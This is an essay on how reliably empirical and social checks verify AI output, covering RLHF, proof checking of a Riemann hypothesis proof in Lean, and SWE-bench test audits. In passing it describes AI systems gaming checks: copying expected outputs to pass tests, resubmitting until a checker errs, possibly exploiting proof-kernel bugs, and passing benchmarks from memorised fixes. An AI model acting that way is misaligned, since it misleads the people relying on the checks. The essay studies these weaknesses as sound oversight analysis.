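# Checking AI answers against the world and against human opinion: where empirical checks stay reliable

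## Two kinds of feedback and what makes a check reliable

People ask AI systems for computer programs, forecasts, business advice and essays, and the systems produce answers faster than anyone can review them. Deciding which answers to trust requires some kind of check. Some checks rest on events, such as whether a program runs or crashes, what number an instrument shows, or whether a predicted thing happens. Others rest on the judgement of a person or another AI system that reads the answer and approves of it or not. The difference matters for training as well as for deciding which answers to trust, because developers use the same checks to train AI systems.

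Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI system for a program that turns the day's orders into a baking schedule, an estimate of how much electricity a new oven will use, a forecast of December's sales, a plan for a second shop, and an argument about whether it would be wrong to replace two long-serving employees with a machine. The owner can test the program in a minute by running it on last week's orders, and can check the estimate by metering the oven for a day. Checking the forecast has to wait until the end of December. The plan is harder to check because the owner will either open the second shop or not, and will never see how the other choice would have gone. If the shop fails, the accounts will do little to show whether the cause was the plan, the manager or a new competitor. The owner can't check the moral argument by measuring something or waiting for a result, but can ask friends, a philosopher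 or another AI system for their reactions.

Feedback on a claim is empirical when it depends on what happens when the claim is tested against the world, regardless of what people think of it, and social when it depends on how people react to the claim. Most people get both. A fund manager gets empirical feedback from the fund's returns and social feedback from the clients who decide whether to invest. Social feedback is still useful, because nobody can rerun every experiment and most of what anyone knows came from parents, teachers and books. But it is a substitute for checking the facts directly, and its quality depends on how much contact the people reacting have had with those facts.

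### Four kinds of target

Which feedback is worth having depends on what the answer is about. Some answers are about facts that someone can check now, such as whether the schedule puts two trays in the same oven at once. Others are about facts that can only be checked later or with a lot of resources. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test on a population. The December forecast and most of the plan for the second shop are also in this second group.

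People's reactions settle some other questions. If the owner also asks for a joke to put in the window and the customers find it funny, they can't all be wrong about whether it is funny. *Social Reality*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, defines this territory as “that which exists, proportional to how much people believe in it”. Opinion is the ground truth here, and a survey can measure it, though the survey may reach too few people or the wrong people, or mistake polite laughter for amusement. A claim about opinion can still be false, as when someone predicts that most customers will like the joke and they don't. Someone can also correctly predict that a false rumour will spread. The important distinction is whether a check tests a claim's accuracy or its appeal.

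Finally, some questions are contested and have no agreed check. The conclusion of the moral argument can't be tested because people disagree about what would count as getting it right, but we can test whether its steps are consistent and whether the two employees would find other work nearby. Most long answers mix several of these targets, and readers may trust the whole answer because the easily checked parts are right. For example, they may accept a bad business plan because its arithmetic and rents are correct.

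### AI that learns from feedback and AI that gives it

An AI system can receive feedback, as it does during training, or give it, as when a student asks a chatbot to mark an essay or a company uses one model to score another's answers. The kind of feedback an AI gives depends on how it checks the work, so AI feedback is not a separate kind of evidence. If the AI runs a student's program and reports the error message, the student gets empirical feedback through the AI. If it only reads the program and gives an opinion, the student gets something closer to social feedback from an unusual reader.

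In training, two methods stand near the two ends of the scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A separate reward model then learns to give every answer a score r, chosen so that differences in score predict the picks:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

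Equal scores mean that people should be equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of two points means that they should prefer A about 88% of the time. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The procedure doesn't record whether an answer was true. In one of the survey's examples, a person asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers the correct answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa, to one that names Jacob Zuma, but the data include only the preference.

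In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer, for example by running tests or comparing it with a known solution. The score is often 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that score 1 more likely. Liu and colleagues note that this removes much of the noise in human preferences but brings a different difficulty, because a score of 1 may be very rare on hard problems. The method also works only where a program can do the scoring, and such a program usually covers a narrow part of quality, as when a test suite checks code but doesn't measure tone or kindness.

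### From the wish to the verdict

No check, not even a test suite or an instrument, puts an answer in fully direct contact with reality. The verdict depends on a specification, which states explicitly what counts as success, and a measurement that applies it, so it can differ from whether someone got what they wanted. Suppose a bakery owner wants a schedule that keeps mornings calm. The specification is that no two trays need the same oven at once, and the measurement is a run on last week's orders. The mornings may still be chaotic even if the schedule passes.

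Two sensible people may choose different specifications for the same system, but once a specification is chosen, whether the program meets it does not depend on them. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, and his conclusion that correctness is “ultimately subjective” goes too far. It is still true that a perfect theorem-prover does not supply the right theorem to prove, and that software that translates a plain-language request into a formal statement may produce one that doesn't match what the person wanted.

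One example is a 2022 argument about air conditioners. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), claimed that portable air conditioners with one hose are far worse than they would be with two, and that buyers fail to notice. A one-hose unit blows air from the room out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. Official ratings and a product-review site suggested that a second hose made little difference, but Wentworth wrote in *Preregistration* that he thought both were probably wrong. He predicted that a second hose would widen the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, predicted 33–43%.

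Wentworth made a second hose from cardboard and tape, hung thermometers around a room and published the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. Adding the second hose increased the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature from 20.6°F to 22.7°F (10%) with the fan on low, and from 18.7°F to 22.2°F (19%) with the fan on high. Both predictions had failed. But a control run with the machine switched off gave a gap of 13.1°F, so much of the apparent cooling did not come from the air conditioner. Probably either the neighbouring rooms were keeping the room cool or it was warming too slowly for an hour's test to show it. Compared with the room's temperature in the control run, one hose cooled it by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, roughly the factor of two that Wentworth had expected.

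Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it for physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general in 1951. A hypothesis makes predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions. Here, the assumptions were that the temperatures had settled, that the outdoor air set the room's temperature when the machine was off, and that the thermometers worked. If the hypothesis and these three assumptions together imply a 50% improvement, and no such improvement appears, logic shows only that at least one of the four is false, not which one. An honest experimenter must therefore be free to blame an assumption, although a stubborn one can always do the same to protect the hypothesis. Independent evidence about the assumption distinguishes the two cases, and the control run provided such evidence. Even so, Wentworth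 told readers to be suspicious of an analysis chosen after the results were in. A fresh run, with the better measure fixed beforehand, would be stronger evidence.

Measuring the temperature could not settle the rest of the dispute. One commenter, an engineer, pointed out that on a hot day the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is what people buy an air conditioner for, so it met that specification.

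Even a check that is "grounded in reality" depends on human choices. The phrase can still usefully mean that, once the specification and the instrument are in place, neither the answer nor its author can change the verdict by persuasion. Wentworth could argue about what 19% meant, but no argument could raise it to 50%. Someone marking an essay is more exposed to persuasion, because the essay being judged also influences the marker's opinion. A check that resists persuasion can still be inaccurate, as when a badly placed thermometer misleads everyone equally. It can also be cheated without persuading anyone, as when a program passes its tests by copying the expected outputs from a file.

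### What makes a task easy to check

Even with a sound check in place, the work of applying it varies enormously between tasks. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei calls the gap in effort between solving and checking the asymmetry of verification, and points out that preparation can widen it. For example, an answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests removes the need to read code line by line.

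Wei lists five properties of an easily verified task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and the verdict comes in degrees, so one can rank many solutions to the same problem. Wei draws a "verifier's law" from these properties: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

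"Law" is too strong a word, since verifiability has no unit of measurement. Wei's main evidence is that most of AI's popular benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is suggestive but one-sided, because there are few hard-to-mark tests on which to compare progress. As Wei also notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular.

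Keles offers a counterexample to the broader idea that AI can learn to do whatever people can verify. A list of prime factors can be checked by multiplying them together, but finding the factors of a very large number is hard, and a wrong list reveals almost nothing about how to make a better one. In chess or programming, one can learn by comparing two imperfect attempts. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the real limit. This is close to Wei's fifth property, and it suggests that the fifth matters more than its place in the list implies. For anyone who wants to trust an answer rather than train a model, the fourth matters most, because a check that tracks quality poorly produces wrong verdicts, however fast and easy it is to run.

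### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope that people can supervise very capable AI depends on the belief that checking work is generally easier than doing it. Wentworth and Christiano disagree about that belief, and their air-conditioner bet was a proxy for this disagreement.

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces to computer science the belief that checking a solution is easier than producing one. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class it can quickly solve. Nearly all specialists believe that NP contains problems outside P, so that checking is sometimes much easier than solving. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program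 that eventually halts. This is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Christiano replied that people's confidence that checking is easier than doing comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. He argued that the halting example relies on awkward cases, which a customer can reject. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile, and a customer who cannot tell whether a program halts can likewise send it back.

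Hillel Wayne points out in his newsletter Computer Things that if a program comes with the claim "it halts in N steps", a checker can test the claim by running the program for N steps. Wentworth's example is hard because the answer comes without its evidence. A formal result also supports Christiano for one kind of work. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows that, in a precise sense, finding true assertions about a program is harder than checking assertions that someone else supplies.

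Wentworth replied that sending work back helps little when the author is trying to deceive, because the checker has to be right about every input and a single input that fools the checker is enough for the deceiver. Wentworth added that reviewing looks easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. Christiano granted that proving arbitrary software secure is much harder than writing secure software, but answered that confirming a specific flaw is usually easy once someone has pointed it out, and that other AI systems could point it out. Christiano gave the example of a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, where a layperson can recognise the entries fairly easily after an explanation. Another participant objected that this yields a list of repaired flaws but never a good reason to believe the list is complete.

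The two positions conflict less than they seem to. One example is enough to show that a flaw exists, but no number of examples can show that there are none, which takes an argument covering every case. Christiano's optimism fits delegated work where a decent chance of catching each error is enough, while Wentworth's pessimism fits work where one missed error is fatal.

They also differ over how common hard checking is in daily life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that most goods in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be, in ways buyers do not know to look for, and that delegating alignment research to AI would go wrong in the same way. The discussion below the post includes other cases, such as a refrigerator meant to best serve its owner's long-term values, or a single part made by one of a hundred workers for a product that then fails. Most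 of these are failures of specification more than of effort. The refrigerator's buyer cannot write down what a correct answer would be, so more computing power would not help. There is little evidence of how large the problem is, since one air conditioner, tested with a measure that had to be replaced, cannot show what is true of most goods.

### When to trust a person as the checker

When nobody can write down the specification, people rely on expert judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about its value, since Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders whose snap decisions were remarkably good. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must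 have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues found nurses who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though the nurses could not at first say how. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, since any reliable public cue would already have moved the price. Experts who make long-range political forecasts fail it too, and in one fifteen-year study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Expertise also varies within a single profession. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but poor at sensing fraud. Confidence is a poor guide to expertise, because intuitions from skill and from guesswork feel the same to the person who has them.

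Feedback can also be prompt, clear and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues by hand without washing in between, which infected the patients and made every prediction come true. Robin Hogarth and colleagues later defined the problem more generally, in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, as a mismatch between the setting in which someone learns and the setting in which they apply the lesson. A teacher who learned to recognise good essays from students' work faces this mismatch when judging essays written by an AI, where fluent prose may no longer indicate understanding.

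### What an accepted answer is worth

Even a good checker errs, and how much its errors matter depends on what it has to check. Let p be the share of answers that are correct before checking. Let a be the accepted-error rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, and b the false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it fails. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct given accepted) = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

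If a checker with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 gets 10,000 answers to fairly easy problems, of which 2,000 are correct, it passes 1,900 correct answers and 800 wrong ones, so about 70% of what it accepts is right. If the same checker gets 10,000 answers to very hard problems, of which 100 are correct, it passes 95 correct answers and 990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of what it accepts is right. The percentage falls, even though the checker's error rates are the same, because the second set has more wrong answers for it to let through.

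| Share correct before checking (p) | a = 0.10 | a = 0.01 | a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |

*Share of accepted answers that are correct, with b = 0.05 throughout.*

On hard problems, the reliability of an accepted answer depends almost entirely on a, the rate of false acceptances. Eliminating false rejections would raise the figure in the bottom-left cell only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Adding a second check with the same error rates would raise it to about 48% if the two checkers make their mistakes independently. If both miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing. An audit, which is a second and more trustworthy check on a sample of accepted answers, should therefore work differently from the check it examines.

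The table also assumes that a stays constant, and selection undermines that assumption. Suppose an AI system cannot solve a problem but may keep submitting attempts until one passes. If each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of twenty is accepted is 88%. Graded scores have a similar weakness. An answer's score is its true quality plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours both high quality and large errors in the answer's favour. If quality and error follow independent bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better in quality.

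The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Liu and colleagues explain why this happens in RLHF. A reward model can be accurate on average over the answers people compared, but badly wrong on the unfamiliar answers that training steers towards. The useful error rate is therefore the one among answers that selection or training has already pushed towards the checker's approval, and a test on ordinary answers can greatly underestimate it.

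## A proof checked by computer: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Programs that check mathematical proofs are among the checkers least likely to accept a wrong answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, gave them an unusually public test by releasing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. This limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value.

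The release of Alpöge's proof consisted of a four-page note and source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). The code ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and there was no paper for referees to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem*, while the verdict on Alpöge's proof took a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

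### Definitions, statements and the kernel

Lean is a proof assistant. People use it to write definitions, statements and proofs, and it checks the proofs. An example on Lean's home page defines a prime as a number n above 1 that no number between 1 and n divides. It then states that every number n above 1 has a prime factor, and proves this by cases. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. If not, some smaller number k above 1 divides n, and by the same theorem k has a prime factor, which must also divide n. Lean accepts any well-formed definition and statement the author chooses, but rejects a proof that doesn't establish the statement.

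Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes the kernel as a couple of thousand lines long. The AI that found the proof does not need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains an invalid step.

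The length of the proof does not make the kernel's check less reliable, because the kernel applies the same rules to every step. A human referee gets tired and skims, and so is more likely to miss an error in a longer proof. With the kernel, a longer proof mostly gives its author more chances to make mistakes that the kernel will catch. People do miss such mistakes. Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, three that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

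Long proofs are still harder to check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and needed a borrowed machine with 96 cores to finish. A longer proof is also more likely to run into any bug the kernel might have. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, reduced both problems for the Riemann proof by posting a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed every check, including a five-hour run through six kernels. It reworks the same argument, so it is not an independent proof.

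Lean's check doesn't explain the proof, so for now mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true without being able to follow all of the reasons. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions stated in classical terms, and proves none of them outright.

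### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the statement as it was typed. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not "whether it is the intended statement". The difference between the two statements can be small. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

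For the Riemann hypothesis the statement is short enough to read in full. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
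| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

The statement would be false without the third line, since the zeta function is zero at −2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the fourth line. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false without the fourth line, for a reason unrelated to primes. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe the construction in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), originally left the line out, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, spotted the problem. The line turned out to change nothing because the value isn't 0, but someone had to check the value to know that.

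Alpöge and Claude did not write this statement, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it before there was any proof to judge. This gives the same protection as writing down a prediction before the test. Something in the 17 million lines of new code could still have changed what the statement's terms meant. To rule this out, the Lean community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the release proves exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

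The release also proves a generalised hypothesis about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. The formal statements of that result come from the release itself, so they have had less scrutiny, but all the statements together still take only about twenty lines. Their length matters because a person has to read them, even though Lean checks the proof. Some other statements require much more reading. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully.

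### Axioms and the soundness of the kernel

A Lean file can assume a statement without proving it, either by declaring a new axiom or by filling a gap with the placeholder "sorry", and later results can then build on it. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and Rubinstein and Sutherland both found that the new theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics also uses. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another allows picking an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object.

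The kernel is harder to vouch for, because it is software. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that it is "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a proof checker. In 2026, AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent asked for a proof might look for such a bug instead. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner calls this worry theoretical, having never seen an agent try it without being told to.

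Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by supervising Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel with a proof that anything it accepts is true in a model built from set theory, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, because the compiler that builds con-leche could have bugs. The translation, con-ron, has a proof that it follows the same checking procedure. A false theorem could pass every kernel only if they all made compatible mistakes despite their different authors, languages and compilers.

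The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other kernels checked the Riemann proof. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. Another kernel, lean4lean, initially rejected five of the 175,187 files because they hit its step limit. They passed once Sutherland raised the limit, so the false rejections only caused a delay. Nanoda and con-leche worked from an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with them.

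Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for both Rubinstein and Sutherland through the coding tool Claude Code, and an auditor might object to that. But Claude did not write the older kernels, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file. That many repetitions would expose a fault in one computer or a dishonest report from one AI.

### A correct proof of a different problem

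Lean checks the proof so reliably that most of the remaining risk lies in the statement being proved. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI from the company Harmonic, a problem by Paul Erdős (number 124 in an online catalogue), and it produced a Lean proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025) opened a discussion titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, where Buzzard asked for someone to confirm that the statement was right "before everyone goes crazy".

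The problem is to determine which numbers can be made by adding powers of a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. Erdős published it in more than one form. The harder form appeared in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, and two of his other papers left out some of its conditions.

| Part of the statement | What Aristotle proved | The 1996 problem |
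|---|---|---|
| Bases d₁, …, dᵣ | All at least 3 | Same |
| Size condition | 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1 | Same |
| Common factors | No condition | No number above 1 divides every base |
| Powers allowed | 1, d, d², … | Only dᵏ and above, for any chosen k ≥ 1 |
| Conclusion | The sums include every large enough number | Same |

The fourth row matters because if 1 counts as a power of each base, a known result called Brown's criterion solves the problem. Suppose all the powers are listed in increasing order. If the list starts with 1, and each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, then sums of entries reach every positive whole number. Let D be any power on the list above 1. The powers of a base d that are smaller than D add up to at least (D − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases and using the size condition gives at least D − 1, as the criterion requires.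 Without the 1s, this argument fails. The bases 3, 4 and 7 can no longer make 5, 6 or 8, and showing that they make every large enough number takes other methods.

The mismatch was between two versions of a question posed by people, and neither the kernel nor Aristotle made an error. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports a separate mistake in the formal version, which came from a collection led by Google DeepMind. That version included an extra condition that nobody had intended, but Aristotle's proof did not need it.

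Such mismatches are fairly common. Contributors to that collection of 7,559 statements have fixed 291 unfaithful ones, and the number still undiscovered is unknown. In OpenAI's release, 290 papers came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Selection makes the problem worse, because an AI system that tries every open problem on a list will tend to solve the easiest first, and a misstated problem is often much easier than the real one. The collection's maintainers regularly run AI provers on it and find that the results mainly expose faulty statements. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran their system on 236 open problems and settled eight. The system also disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem since the early 2000s, because that version lacked a condition.

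That error was easy to notice, since a disproof of a known theorem must mean the statement is wrong. When an AI proves a statement that is too weak, the proof doesn't reveal the problem. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but weaker evidence that it includes everything it should.

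### Proofs about software

People also use proof checkers on computer programs, where there is more to take on trust. Suppose an AI system writes a proof that the test programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time).

No test suite could establish this, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. But the result does not cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or other software that uses the library. It also does not show that the programs give the right answers, since a program can be wrong without misusing memory.

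A user must also trust the link between the proof and the program. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a typical arrangement for cryptographic code written in Rust. One set of tools translates the code into Lean, libraries supply the formal specifications, and AI systems write proofs that the translated code meets the specifications. The kernel checks those proofs, but a mistake in the translation or the specification could leave it checking a correct theorem about the wrong program. Code outside the verified part can also have bugs. Someone who looked for bugs in a compression tool verified in Lean found the most serious one in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, and another in a part of the tool that nobody had verified.

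A proof check is therefore mechanical but not empirical. It shows what follows from a set of definitions, which is enough for the Riemann hypothesis because numbers and the zeta function are whatever mathematicians define them to be. A proof about software relies on definitions of how a processor and its memory behave, but no kernel can check whether a particular computer's chip behaves that way.

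## Code graded by tests: the SWE-bench audits

Few programs come with the complete formal specification that a proof needs, so programmers mostly check their work by running it on examples. A test is a short program that calls the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Testing is fast and takes little effort, but someone has to choose the inputs and write down the expected results, and poor choices can fail correct code or pass faulty code. Several groups have audited the test results of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks for AI systems, and their audits show how often each error happens.

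### From a bug report to a task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Users report a project's bugs in posts called issues. Someone who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

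For each task, an AI system gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it. The second group, typically about 50 tests, passed both before and after, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The patch passes only if every test in both groups passes, but it doesn't have to resemble the original fix. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks.

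One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` should list every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed x = 0, which is a solution whenever a is a multiple of p, because 0ⁿ and a then both leave remainder 0. In the report's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the list should have included 0 but didn't.

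An AI system could fix this by adding 0 to the list when p divides a. That does everything the report requests, but it would still fail the task because the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, while the task includes the text of only one. The pull request also made the function work when p is not prime, which the AI system has no way of knowing. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often wrote the fix that the text describes and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

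### Correct fixes that the tests reject

OpenAI had already tried to remove tasks like this one. In 2024 it had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and published the 500 that passed, including the SymPy task, as SWE-bench Verified. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

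They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name comes from the original fix and doesn't appear in the issue, so the tests crash before they start if a correct fix uses any other name. In another 26 problems, as in the SymPy task, the tests covered behaviour that the description leaves out. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

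The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and a broken test is one reason for failing. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The sample also missed tasks with tests so weak that wrong fixes pass, since models seem to solve those tasks easily.

If flawed tests make 82 tasks nearly impossible, a model that knows only the issue and the code should score at most about 84%, plus a few lucky guesses. But newer models score well above that. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 5 passed about 97% of the tasks overall, including 98% of those that should take a person under 15 minutes, 97% of those that should take up to an hour and 90% of those that should take one to four hours.

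Part of the explanation is probably that the answers were in the models' training data, since the projects are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number. Patches like these can be correct and should then pass the tests, but the resulting score doesn't show that the model could fix a bug it had never seen.

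### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on it rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

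OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the auditors reached their verdicts. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times by exploring the project's code, running the tests and studying how attempts had failed. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task from the description, the tests and the original fix before seeing any of the AI's analysis. Cases in which they disagreed went to a further review.

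The review with AI agents labelled 200 tasks as broken (27% of the benchmark) and the engineers labelled 249 (34%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The flaws fall into four types, which can make the tests reject correct code or accept incorrect code.

| Flaw | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't specify | False rejection |
| The description omits a requirement that the tests enforce | False rejection |
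| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | False rejection |
| The tests cover too little of the requested feature | Accepted error |

The two reviews differed most on the last type, tests that cover too little. The engineers chose it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the review with AI agents for only 4.1%. These tests are hard to notice because someone has to think of a wrong solution that would pass, whereas overly strict tests produce failed attempts that reviewers can examine. The true share of weak tests may be higher than either figure, since neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

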